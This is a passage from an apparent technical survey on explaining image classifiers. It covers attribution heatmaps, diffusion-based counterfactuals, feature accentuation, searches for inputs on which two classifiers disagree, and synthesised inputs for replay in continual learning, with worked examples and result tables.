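Attribution leaves the input unchanged. For the dog at $(1, -0.5)$, fur adds 3 points to the first breed's score and the ears subtract 0.5, so an attribution of that score puts nearly all the weight on the fur, even though the fur does not affect the choice between the breeds. An attribution of the difference $S_2 - S_1$, which is 1 here, puts all the weight on the ears.

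Deep networks need a rule for passing such contributions back through the layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the best-known methods, starts with the class score and divides the share $A_j$ of each unit among the units that feed it:

$$A_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, A_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ adds to the input of unit $j$. The shares in each layer add up to the class score, and the shares of the pixels form a heatmap. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used this method on a classifier that separates smiling from unsmiling faces. They had put a watermark in the corner of every photograph and made it bolder in most of the smiling ones. The heatmaps lit up at the watermark, and for some faces they largely ignored the mouth.

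A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. A bright patch over a watermark doesn't show whether the watermark's presence, wording or boldness matters. A counterfactual for the same classifier made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged, which shows that boldness matters.

### When the smallest change is invisible

Taken literally, the definition of a counterfactual leads straight back to adversarial noise. If the score of class $c$ is $m$ points behind the leading class $k$, and the scores are roughly linear near $x$, the boundary is at a distance of about

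$$\frac{m}{\lVert \nabla S_k(x) - \nabla S_c(x) \rVert}.$$

For the dog this is $1/2$. For a colour photograph with slopes as small as those in the earlier noise example, closing a 10-point gap takes a change of less than a tenth of a grey level per value. Rounding the image to whole levels would remove that change. Although it is the smallest change that alters the class, it explains nothing to a person.

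Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, therefore require the new image to be realistic and keep the other content of the photograph, as well as to differ only slightly from the original and receive a new label. They steer a diffusion model with the gradient of a sum of three terms: the classifier's loss for the new class, the pixel-by-pixel distance from the original, and a measure of how different the two images look. The diffusion model serves as a prior, as it did in EnergyDPS.

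Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, do this with Stable Diffusion for any image classifier. They first find the starting noise and text encoding that reproduce the photograph. They then replace the name of the old class with the new one in the prompt, and adjust the noise and the encodings to raise the log-probability of the new class. Their distance counts only changes to the background:

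$$d(x', x) = \lVert (1 - m) \odot (x' - x) \rVert^2,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere, so the object may change freely. They apply this to the pixels and also to Stable Diffusion's compressed version of the image.

In a study, 30 participants rated these counterfactuals realistic 76.0% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an earlier diffusion method. They preferred the new counterfactuals in 59.5% of cases and the earlier ones in 18.1%. But the mask builds in the assumption that the classifier relies on the object rather than the background. If a classifier recognises water birds by the water, the smallest change to what it relies on is to replace the water with land, which the distance penalises. Changing the class name in the prompt also introduces what Stable Diffusion has learned about the new class before the classifier has any influence. A convincing picture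 of a different bird may therefore reveal little about why the classifier chose its label.

Augustin and colleagues reversed the mask to study hidden units that other researchers had linked to backgrounds, so that the object had to stay the same while the search raised or lowered a unit's activation. For a unit associated with "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed sand. The crab barely changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly. They also started from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator and maximised a direction in the last hidden layer linked to "great white shark". Only the surface of the water changed noticeably, yet the classifier then labelled both pictures as great white sharks. This is much stronger evidence of a false cue than a class image of a shark surrounded by water, because the altered pictures contain no shark.

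Some odd details in counterfactuals are harder to interpret. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes counterfactuals from "young" to "old" that gave some women dark patches on the chin. It traces the patches to the correlation between beards and age among the men in the data, and treats them as artefacts to remove. Removing them makes better portraits, but if the classifier uses a dark chin as evidence of age, the patches are the most useful part of the explanation. One could check by darkening the chins in other photographs of young women and measuring whether the probability of "old" rises.

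### Strengthening a feature in a photograph

DeepDream also starts from a photograph, but it soon covers the picture with patterns that have nothing to do with it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) restrains the search by comparing activations instead of pixels. With a random transformation $\tau$ at each step, its full objective is

$$\max_{x'} \; h_i(\tau(x')) - \lambda \, \lVert h_\ell(\tau(x')) - h_\ell(\tau(x)) \rVert.$$

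The first term strengthens the unit's response. The second keeps the activations in layer $\ell$ close to those of the original photograph under the same transformation. The unit can also be a class score. Each step averages over 16 random crops with added noise, and the search runs over Fourier coefficients.

With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), new objects appear all over the picture, while with a very large $\lambda$ hardly anything visible changes. The result also depends on which layer is penalised. A penalty on pixels produces faint patterns across the whole image, a penalty on late layers allows distortions, and one on fairly early layers mostly exaggerates details that are already there. These changes can help explain mistakes. In a photograph of a barber's shop that the network had labelled as a truck, strengthening "truck" turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck.

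The method can also add something to the picture that the network did not detect there. *Feature Accentuation* demonstrates this with a photograph of an iguana, by strengthening the class scores that the photograph had lowered most. Optimising for "school bus" produced parts of a bus, though nothing in the iguana had counted as evidence for one. A viewer who saw only the result would reasonably conclude that something had. The remedy is to show the changes only where an attribution heatmap marks the original photograph as important, and to scale the heatmap by its values over many photographs. Without that common scale, even a faint trace of a feature would look bright in a picture that contains nothing stronger.

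Accentuated images did better than ordinary feature visualisations on the processing-path test. Their activations were more similar to those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were to one another. Much of this similarity follows from the method, which starts from a photograph and penalises departures from its activations, so the result is weak evidence that the added details explain the response.

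A test with people was less favourable. Participants saw a photograph that activated a unit strongly but in an unusual way, then chose which of two similar photographs also activated it. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the photographs that activate the unit most, and 50.3% with no explanation. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage ($p = 0.021$), but the standard errors of the three averages are about 5 points, so the 2.5-point lead over photographs is weak evidence that accentuated images work better.

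### Inputs on which two classifiers disagree

Sometimes we want to know how a classifier differs from another one, such as a possible replacement or an earlier version. Making a class image for each classifier separately is a poor way to find out, because most of what the images show may be common to both.

Suppose $f$ is the dog classifier above, which separates the breeds by their ears, and $g$ separates them by fur, with $p_1^g = 1/(1 + e^{-2a})$. Among inputs of length 1, $p_1^f - p_1^g$ is highest at $(-0.71, 0.71)$, a dog with upright ears and very little fur, to which $f$ gives a first-breed probability of 0.80 and $g$ only 0.20. Maximising the probability under $f$ alone would lead to $(0, 1)$, where $g$ gives 0.5. The disagreement search finds a larger difference between the classifiers, but the dog it finds may not exist. If every dog with upright ears has thick fur, the two classifiers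 could agree on every real photograph.

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) used this idea to compare networks as models of human recognition. It started from random noise and used gradient ascent to change the image, raising a score that is high when two networks assign the image to different classes. The search can fail, for instance if both networks have the same decision boundaries. If it succeeds, at least one of the networks must be wrong, because the image cannot belong to both classes. Both may be wrong, because an image that started as noise often belongs to neither class.

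Augustin and colleagues moved the search into Stable Diffusion. They start with the prompt "a photograph of a …" and the name of the class, and then adjust the starting noise and the text encodings at every denoising step to maximise

$$p_c^f(x') - p_c^g(x').$$

Stable Diffusion's sampler adds no fresh noise here, so the image is a fixed function of these quantities and backpropagation can run through the whole process. Averaging the gradient over several noisy crops of the image makes adversarial patterns less likely.

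They first compared an adversarially trained vision transformer with a standard one of the same size. Both usually recognised the starting images. After the search, the objects kept their shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and the standard network no longer gave the class any confidence. Searching in the other direction produced rich textures and less familiar shapes. This fits earlier findings that robust networks rely more on shape. The images alone do not show how much each network contributes to the difference. The smooth surfaces could reflect the standard network's reliance on texture as much as the robust network's ability to classify without it.

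In another comparison, Augustin and colleagues could tell which classifier was wrong. They compared ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with CLIP, which was used without any training on ImageNet labels. CLIP chose the class whose name best matched the image. The search for images that only CLIP would accept found waffles for "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table for "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge for "steel arch bridge". The errors were much the same when a vision transformer replaced ConvNeXt, which suggests that they came from CLIP. Augustin and colleagues then collected real photographs of the same things, and CLIP made the same mistakes. In the ImageNet validation set, CLIP labelled 14% of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

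The comparison of ConvNeXt-B with a vision transformer was less conclusive. Maximising ConvNeXt's confidence in "goblet" while minimising the transformer's confidence in it produced images of empty wine glasses, which ConvNeXt labelled as goblets and the transformer as red wine. Both were wrong because ImageNet has no class for an empty wine glass. Augustin and colleagues argue that consistent behaviour of this kind can warn of failures after release that no test set would reveal. That is true if users will photograph empty glasses, but the same disagreement would be irrelevant for a system that sorts pictures of birds. The objective does not take account of what either classifier will be used for.

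*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured how far such images depend on the networks the search targets. It used a disagreement search, constrained by an image generator, on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The four differed markedly from human judgements of the resulting images, even where all participants gave the same answer. Classifiers that the search had not directly targeted agreed with people more, so part of the effect was specific to the targets. But on the same images, 17 additional robust classifiers still agreed with individual participants only 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

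### Comparing two models through real photographs

One can avoid synthetic images altogether by looking for existing photographs that two models treat differently. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, look for groups of photographs that are close together in the activations of model A but not in those of model B. For each photograph $i$, they rank all the others by distance in each model. If photograph $j$ has rank $r_A$ in one and $r_B$ in the other, the difference is

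$$G_{ij} = \tanh\left( \gamma \, \frac{r_A - r_B}{\min(r_A, r_B)} \right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the value levels off. Dividing by the smaller rank gives weight to close neighbours. Ranks of 1 and 101 give a fraction of −100, while ranks of 500 and 600 give −0.2, although both pairs differ by 100. A clustering algorithm then picks out groups with strongly negative values, and a user sees each group as a grid of 9 to 25 photographs.

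Kondapaneni and colleagues tested this on pairs of models whose differences they knew. In one test, two networks were trained on digits, some of them upside down. The first learned the same label for a digit either way up, and the second learned separate labels. As expected, the grids for the first network mixed upright and inverted sixes, sevens and nines. In another test, they removed the concept "spotted wing" from a bird model, and the grids showed that the reduced model mixed birds with and without spots. Methods that extract features from each model separately, including sparse autoencoders, mostly missed such differences because they found nearly the same prominent features in both models.

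For models with unknown differences, the method showed that DINOv2 separated gibbons with tan fur from those with white fur on the chin, while its predecessor DINO mixed them. The method also scored highest on how often two photographs in a grid are closer together in A than in B. This measure is nearly the criterion it uses to choose the photographs, so the tests with known differences are better evidence.

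Using only real photographs rules out adversarial noise, but it also excludes anything missing from the collection, such as stone bridges if the collection contains only steel ones. A difference in activations also need not affect a prediction. In a comparison on maple trees, only some of the groups corresponded to differences in classification. A disagreement search does guarantee a difference in the output, but the input it finds may never occur in practice.

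### How well counterfactuals expose false cues

Delzer and Bender give the best recent evidence on whether counterfactuals find the cues a classifier should not use. They trained ResNet-18 networks on small data sets in which a false cue nearly always accompanied a class. They left one data set, of medical images of ovarian follicles, unchanged. Each of the others had 800 training images and came in two versions. In one version, the cue matched the label in 98% of images in both classes, and in the other, only one class was skewed.

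The method they tested, counterfactual knowledge distillation, works as follows:

1. Generate four counterfactuals for every image.
2. Ask a teacher whether the class has really changed. A face with a bolder watermark, for example, is still not smiling.
3. Add the images whose class has not really changed to the training data, with their original labels.
4. Retrain the last layer of the network.

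The search combines a diffusion model with a smoother copy of the classifier to avoid adversarial noise. Delzer and Bender compared the result with four correction methods that need to know which images contain the cue. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. The fourth column shows the best of these methods in each row when given the true cue labels. The last column shows whether clustering attribution heatmaps produced cue labels that could be used in place of the true ones.

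| Data set and false cue | Before | Counterfactuals | Best of four other methods | Heatmap labels usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness, both classes | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | Yes |
| Squares, one class | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | Yes |
| Smiling, watermark, both classes | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | Yes |
| Smiling, one class | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | No |
| Blond hair, gender, both classes | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | No |
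| Blond hair, one class | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | No |
| Tumour tissue, hospital's colour cast, both classes | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | No |
| Tumour tissue, one class | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 | Yes |
| Follicle maturity, follicle size | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 | Yes |

Counterfactuals came first in six of the nine cases, even though the comparison favours the other methods by picking the best of four each time. The heatmap labels were almost perfect for background brightness. For the watermark, they were poor in the group that mattered, as only 20% of the images that the clustering marked as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark actually had one. No clustering separated the images by gender, which depends on many features spread over the face.

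The failed counterfactuals for tumour tissue looked plausible and did not resemble noise. Delzer and Bender could not work out what was wrong with them, because judging such images takes expertise in tissue pathology. When the subject is unfamiliar, a counterfactual can be as hard to interpret as a class image.

These figures measure accuracy after retraining, not whether a person who looks at the counterfactuals notices the cue. The teacher was a second network, trained on data without the correlation, and it judged every image. An expert would have to judge thousands of images or rely on a sample. Some of the gain may also come from having more training images. Bender helped develop the method, so an independent comparison would be useful. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also relies on data sets with known false cues, six in total, including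 ones that pair blond hair with gender and tumour tissue with the hospital.

Weng and colleagues use their diffusion method to test a suspected cue more directly, by changing the cue instead of the class. If a classifier for heart disease may be relying on pacemakers, they remove the pacemaker from an X-ray, leave the rest of the patient's anatomy as it was, and measure how much the classifier's confidence changes. To check the test itself, they train classifiers on data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients with the disease have the cue, and compare the changes in confidence. If removing the pacemaker also alters the outline of the heart, either edit could explain the change in confidence, so their method confines the edit to a small region that it computes from the differences between the original and edited images.

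## Inputs synthesised for replay and for maximal forgetting

Continual learning uses synthesised inputs as training data. Replay counters catastrophic forgetting by mixing examples of earlier classes into later training, but privacy rules or limited storage may rule out keeping the original images. The trained network can then be used to synthesise substitutes, through a search much like activation maximisation. Some methods search for inputs that best stand in for the original images, and others for inputs on which the network's performance would drop most after further training.

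### Matching the network's stored statistics

Images that only maximise the log-probability of a class make poor training data. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) tested such images with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's class probabilities. A student trained only on these synthetic images classified about 13% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

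Their method, DeepInversion, uses information that most convolutional networks already hold. A batch normalisation layer rescales activations, and for this purpose it keeps a running mean and variance of each channel from training. DeepInversion searches for a batch of images whose activations have similar means and variances, by maximising

$$\log p_c(\hat x) - R(\hat x) - \alpha \sum_\ell \left( \lVert \mu_\ell(\hat x) - \mu_\ell \rVert + \lVert \sigma^2_\ell(\hat x) - \sigma^2_\ell \rVert \right).$$

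Here $R$ combines the usual penalties on total variation and large pixel values. The means and variances of the batch in layer $\ell$ are $\mu_\ell(\hat x)$ and $\sigma^2_\ell(\hat x)$, and the stored means and variances are $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma^2_\ell$. The table gives the student's accuracy as terms are added to the search objective.

| The search uses | VGG-11 teaches VGG-11 | ResNet-34 teaches ResNet-18 |
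|---|---|---|
| Log-probability only | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| Also the usual penalties | 36.59% | 29.98% |
| Also the stored statistics | 84.16% | 91.43% |
| Also disagreement with the student | 90.78% | 93.26% |
| The teacher itself | 92.34% | 95.42% |

The term in the fourth row rewards disagreement between teacher and student, so the search keeps producing examples the student has not yet learned.

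The stored statistics describe all the training images together, whereas VITAL matches photographs of one class. The stored statistics also don't record which features occur together. If two channels are each active in half the images, their means and variances are the same whether they are always active together or never. A synthesised image can therefore match the statistics while combining features in a way that no photograph does. *Stop Marginalizing My Dreams* (2026) proposes a covariance estimator, which would record how channels vary together.

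### Replay without photographs

To add classes to a trained network, Yin and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the old network and synthesise 250 images for each class it knows.
2. Give a second copy extra outputs for the new classes.
3. Train the second copy on labelled photographs of the new classes and, in equal numbers, on the synthetic images, with the frozen network's class probabilities as targets.

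In this way, a ResNet-18 already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes learned to classify 200 species of bird and then 102 kinds of flower. Its accuracy, averaged over the three data sets, was 74.61%, compared with 76.18% when real photographs replaced the synthetic images and 41.72% for a method that used no images of old classes.

But DeepInversion did no better than the method without old images, and sometimes slightly worse, on the usual tests of continual learning, which divide the classes of a single data set into tasks at random. Yin and colleagues suspected that synthetic images can replace old photographs only when the new classes look different from the old ones.

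### Synthetic against real

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Always Be Dreaming*, traced the failure to a shortcut. During training, every photograph shows a new class and every synthetic image represents an old one. The network can therefore separate new from old classes by detecting whether an image is synthetic, regardless of what it depicts. In the test, it assigns photographs of old classes to the new classes.

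To check this, they trained a network on ten classes of CIFAR-100 and then on ten others, using DeepInversion's training procedure. They compared groups of images by the distance between their average activations in the last hidden layer,

$$d(A, B) = \left\lVert \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma_A} \right\rVert,$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of each activation in group $A$. Photographs of the first ten classes turned out to be further from synthetic images of those same classes than from photographs of the other ten.

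Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) had already encountered the problem in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, using a system that replayed compressed images. The classifier received images of old classes only after compression and reconstruction, and tended to assign every uncompressed photograph to the latest task. Compressing and reconstructing the new photographs in the same way raised accuracy considerably. This is direct evidence for the shortcut, because the change removed the difference in appearance without altering the classes.

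### Training that makes the shortcut useless

Smith and colleagues changed the training instead, because compressing every photograph does not help when the old images come from a search. Their classification loss for new photographs compares only the new classes with one another, so the network cannot lower it by detecting synthetic images. A second loss keeps the last hidden layer's activations close to those of the old network, with most weight on the features that matter to the old classes. Only the final layer learns to separate old classes from new ones.

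After learning CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the network classified all 100 classes with 33.7% accuracy using this procedure and 10.9% using DeepInversion's, although both synthesised inputs the same way. Replacing the restricted classification loss with an ordinary one lowered accuracy to 16.5%. Simple replay of 2,000 stored photographs gave 24.0%, but BiC, a more elaborate method that also stores photographs, reached 45.9%.

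In *R-DFCIL*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) keep the restricted loss but constrain the new photographs more loosely. They try to keep the angle formed by any three photographs in a transformed version of the old network's activations roughly the same in the new network, while letting the activations themselves change. They report gains of 8 to 10 percentage points over *Always Be Dreaming* on three data sets.

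A further problem lies in the search target. Many different patterns of activation give the same class a high probability, and most of them may be unlike those of real photographs. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning*, therefore fit a normal distribution to each class's activations while its photographs are still available. Later they draw activation vectors from it and search for images that produce them. The class label drops out of the objective altogether. Their comparison on CIFAR-100 gives the accuracy on all classes, in per cent, after the last task:

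| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 20.48 | 11.26 | 5.63 |
| *Always Be Dreaming* | 48.84 | 36.75 | 24.40 |
| *R-DFCIL* | 49.87 | 41.80 | 31.54 |
| Tong and colleagues | 52.38 | 43.90 | 32.60 |
| Training on all classes at once | 70.59 | 70.59 | 70.59 |

A network that classified the last task perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 20%, 10% and 5%, so DeepInversion preserved almost no accuracy on earlier tasks. *R-DFCIL* beats *Always Be Dreaming* by 1 to 7 points in this table, less than Gao and colleagues reported. Even the best method loses more than half of the attainable accuracy over 20 tasks.

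Medical imaging is a natural application of synthesised replay, because hospitals are often not allowed to keep patients' data. Ayromlou, Abolmaesumi and colleagues (2022), in *Class Impression for Data-free Incremental Learning*, used 11,062 ultrasound videos of the heart from five standard views. Their network learned two views first, then the others one at a time. They started DeepInversion's search from the average image of each class, which is informative because hearts share the same anatomy. They also added a loss that pulls synthetic and real images of the same class together.

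They report an accuracy of 73.3% on all five views, compared with 32.78% for *Always Be Dreaming*, but they also give the gain as 31.34 points, which would mean an accuracy of about 64%. Removing the loss that aligns synthetic with real images hurt performance most. That loss uses unlabelled test images, and the starting averages come from the old patients, so the method depends on more real data than the phrase "data-free" suggests.

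### The same shortcut with realistic pictures

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) tests whether Qwen-Image, a modern text-to-image model, can solve the problem by making the synthetic images look real. While the photographs of a class are available, another model writes detailed captions for them. Qwen-Image later turns the captions into replay images.

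With CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, plain replay of these images gave an accuracy of 33.27%, averaged over the tests after each task. Images from the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 32.65%, so a better generator made almost no difference. The network still did well when it had to choose only among the classes of one task, so it could still tell the old classes apart. When it had to choose among all 100 classes, it put most photographs from the first nine tasks into the tenth, because it associated real photographs with new classes.

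The remedy, DREAM, also generates synthetic images of the new classes and compares them with real photographs of the same classes to find the directions in activation space along which they differ. It assumes that synthetic and real images of the old classes differ in the same way, so it dampens these directions for all images and aligns what remains. Accuracy rose to 69.73%, close to the 70.45% from training on all the data seen so far. Removing the directions completely, instead of dampening them by 80%, lowered accuracy to 56.92%, so they must also carry some information about the classes.

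### The examples that the next update would damage

Replay wastes effort on examples the network is in no danger of forgetting. Learning to recognise nines may make it worse at recognising fours and sevens, which look similar, without affecting zeros. Maximally interfered retrieval (Aljundi et al., 2019) looks for the examples at risk of being forgotten.

When a batch of new images arrives, the method first calculates the weights $\theta^v$ that an ordinary training step on the batch would produce. It then measures how much this step would raise the loss on an old example $x$ with label $y$:

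$$I(x) = L_{\theta^v}(x, y) - L_\theta(x, y).$$

Finally, it returns to the original weights $\theta$ and trains on the new batch together with the old examples for which $I$ is largest. In the simplest version, the old examples are stored photographs. The method draws 50 at random and replays the ten most affected. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with 100 stored photographs per class, this reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for random replay. With 20 per class, the gain over random replay was smaller, from 27.5% to 29.8%.

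Another version stores no photographs and uses a small generator that has learned to draw the old classes. Gradient ascent then runs over the generator's code $z$, as in the searches with learned priors, to maximise

$$\mathrm{KL}\left( p^{\text{before}}(G(z)) \,\|\, p^{\text{after}}(G(z)) \right) - \alpha H\left( p^{\text{before}}(G(z)) \right).$$

The first term is large when the step would greatly change the class probabilities for the generated image $G(z)$. It replaces the loss increase because a generated image has no true label. The entropy $H$ is large when the classifier was unsure before the step, so the second term steers the search away from ambiguous images. Another constraint keeps the codes in a batch apart. The search starts from the codes of the incoming images and runs for only a few iterations, which can turn a nine into a similar-looking four.

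On handwritten digits split into five tasks, the method reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for random images from a generator. In a separate test of its components, the full method scored 83.0%, but without the entropy term it scored 78.3%, below the 80.0% for random images. The network's classification of an image that falls between two digits changes easily, but replaying that image teaches the network little about either digit. Aljundi and colleagues concluded that generators trained in sequence were not yet good enough to use on CIFAR-10.

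### Anchors and simulated forgetting

A single training step is a short horizon. Chaudhry, Gordo and colleagues (2020), in *Using Hindsight to Anchor Past Knowledge in Continual Learning*, want the input that the network will have forgotten most by the end of all its tasks. For a class $y$ in task $t$, this would be the $x$ that maximises

$$L_{\theta_T}(x, y) - L_{\theta_t}(x, y),$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after task $t$ and $\theta_T$ the weights after the last task. Nobody knows $\theta_T$ in advance, so their method, Hindsight Anchor Learning, simulates the forgetting with past data:

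1. After task $t$, make a temporary copy of the network and train it for one pass over a small store of past examples. Call its weights $\theta_M$.
2. For each class of the task, start from a random image $e$ and fix the label $y$.
3. Change the image by gradient ascent on $L_{\theta_M}(e, y) - L_{\theta_t}(e, y) - \gamma \lVert \phi(e) - \phi_t \rVert^2$, where $\phi(e)$ are the activations that feed the final layer and $\phi_t$ is their running average over the task's images.
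4. Keep the finished image as the anchor for that class and discard the temporary copy.
5. In later tasks, penalise any training step that would change the network's outputs at the anchors.

The last term in step 3 keeps the anchor typical of the task. An example with two classes shows why this matters. Let $m$ be the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Suppose the temporary training lowers $m$ by 1 on every input, a typical image has $m = 4$, and the penalty is $0.03(m-4)^2$.

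| Lead before | Loss before | Loss after | Increase | Increase minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 5.01 | 0.99 | −0.93 |

The loss increases most on the input that the classifier already gets badly wrong, which has no correct answer to protect. With the penalty, the best of the four inputs lies on the boundary between the classes. This agrees with Chaudhry and colleagues' plots of anchors for handwritten digits. The anchors' pixels placed them among the images of their class, but their activations placed them at the edge of the class, close to the decision boundary.

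They tested the method on four benchmarks, in which the network saw each training image once and could store one example per class and task. In the first two, each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits in a fixed way or rotates the digits by a fixed angle. The table gives the average accuracy (in per cent) over all tasks at the end of training.

| Benchmark | No replay | Random replay | Maximally interfered retrieval | Anchors | All tasks together |
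|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 53.5 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 73.6 | 83.0 |
| Rotated digits | 41.9 | 65.9 | – | 68.4 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 68.3 |
| miniImageNet | 34.7 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 51.6 | 63.5 |

In the last two benchmarks the network is given the task each test image belongs to, so these figures don't measure confusion between old and new classes. The method stores anchors as well as replay examples, so to make the comparison fair, Chaudhry and colleagues let random replay store two examples per class instead of one. It reached 71.9% on shuffled digits and 58.6% on CIFAR-100, still less than with anchors. Simulated forgetting was also a good substitute for the real future tasks, since anchors made with those tasks raised accuracy only to 73.9% and 61.1%.

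### What the three kinds of input reveal

All these searches can climb a gradient with respect to an image, but they answer different questions:

| Search | What it looks for | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | The highest class score | What raises the score, whether or not photographs contain it |
| DeepInversion | Images that can replace the training data | Which images are consistent with both the label and the network's stored averages |
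| Interfered retrieval and anchors | The greatest increase in loss | Where a particular round of training would change the classifier's answer |

The third kind of search depends on two sets of weights, from before and after new training. An image is not useful to the search if the new training leaves the classifier's response to it unchanged, however high its class score. The result therefore describes a weakness of the classifier under a certain kind of training, and different training could produce a different anchor. It need not show what the classifier normally uses to recognise the class.

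An image can work well for replay without capturing what the network knows. *Automatic Recall Machines* (Ji, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence. Its method starts from the images in the current batch and changes their pixels to maximise the difference between the network's outputs before and after an update, while steering away from the classes in the batch. The results looked like the old classes for handwritten digits, but for CIFAR-10 they looked like the starting photographs with some noise added.

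The synthetic images still worked as replay. Training with 100 of them at each update gave an accuracy of 26.4%, compared with 22.4% for random replay from a store of 100 real photographs, though the synthetic images had the advantage of being new each time. Ji and colleagues also found that the weight gradients from the synthetic images were more similar to those from photographs of the old class than to those from photographs of the class in the starting image. So an image that looks like a frog to a person could help preserve the class "ship".

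Confident classification doesn't reliably show that a synthesised image resembles a real one either, as the fooling images showed. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a network's highest class probabilities had similar distributions for real images of a class and for synthesised images that people could not recognise.

An image used for replay only has to push the weights in a useful direction, and a pattern that people cannot see may do this. An explanation, however, has to show a person what the network responds to in photographs. Realistic images can also work badly for replay, as the pictures from Qwen-Image did until DREAM changed the training. Accuracy after replay depends on the training procedure as well as the images, and Smith and colleagues roughly tripled it by changing only the procedure.

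DeepInversion's images are easier to read than most, but they can still mislead. Gao and colleagues mention that a synthetic fish may contain many features of a bird. Yin and colleagues noticed that their images kept details such as the heads of bears and reduced the background to plain green or blue. They suggest that the network may have learned to keep only what helps it classify, or that the similar backgrounds may come from starting every search with the same kind of noise, but the images alone are not enough to tell which.

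## What a classifier keeps and loses: activation maximisation against other measures

After a classifier learns a new task, its accuracy on an old one does not show which features it has stopped using. One way to find out would be to compare a class image made before the new task with one made afterwards. A small example shows what this comparison can reveal and miss.

Suppose the score for "fire engine" depends on only two features, the shape of a lorry, $a$, and red paint, $b$:

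$$S_{\text{old}} = 2a + b, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = 2a.$$

The classifier has stopped using the colour. For inputs of length 1, the old score peaks at $(0.89, 0.45)$ and the new one at $(1, 0)$. Both inputs show mainly a lorry, so the two images look alike. Maximising the old score minus the new one gives $(0, 1)$, or pure red. This applies the disagreement objective to two stages of the same classifier.

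| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise each score | $(0.89, 0.45)$ before, $(1, 0)$ after | Which input gets the highest score? |
| Maximise the old score minus the new one | $(0, 1)$ | Which input has lost the most points? |
| Gradient times input, for a white fire engine at $(1, 0)$ | 2 points from shape and 0 from colour, both before and after | How much does each feature add to this photograph's score? |
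| Linear probe for $b$ | Reads $b$ perfectly, both before and after | Is the colour still available to a new classifier? |

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by its slope. It shows no change for the white fire engine because there is no red paint, but for a fire engine with $b = 0.5$, the colour's contribution would drop from 0.5 to 0. The linear probe shows no change because the red paint is still in the input whether or not the classifier uses it.

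Even accuracy can fail to reveal the loss if the test set has no half-hidden fire engines. If a rival class always scores 1.5, a fire engine at $(1, 0.2)$ is still classified correctly when its score drops from 2.2 to 2, but a half-hidden one at $(0.6, 0.6)$ is misclassified when its score drops from 1.8 to 1.2.

### Shrinking scores and false alarms

Comparing class images misses the change if the whole score shrinks. Suppose the new score is $a + 0.5b$, half the old one. The best input of length 1 is still $(0.89, 0.45)$, so the two class images are identical. But this input now scores 1.12, less than the rival's 1.5, so the classifier no longer labels any input of this length a fire engine. The difference search again returns $(0.89, 0.45)$, which correctly shows that the score has fallen for the class as a whole.

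The difference search can also raise false alarms. If training subtracts $b$ from the score of every class, no prediction changes, but the search still returns pure red. Srinivas and Fleuret found this arbitrariness in individual class scores. It is therefore safer to compare log-probabilities, calculated over only the old classes because the later classifier has additional outputs.

In a deep network, two sets of weights also respond differently to fine-grained noise, and their responses may differ most on such noise. The difference search therefore needs a regulariser too, such as the penalty that keeps hindsight anchors near typical images.

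### Features depend on the classes learned together

When a feature disappears from a score, the classifier has not necessarily become worse. If the first task is to tell fire engines from white vans, red paint is good evidence. If a later task adds red buses, red paint no longer separates all the classes, and a classifier that relies less on it may be better.

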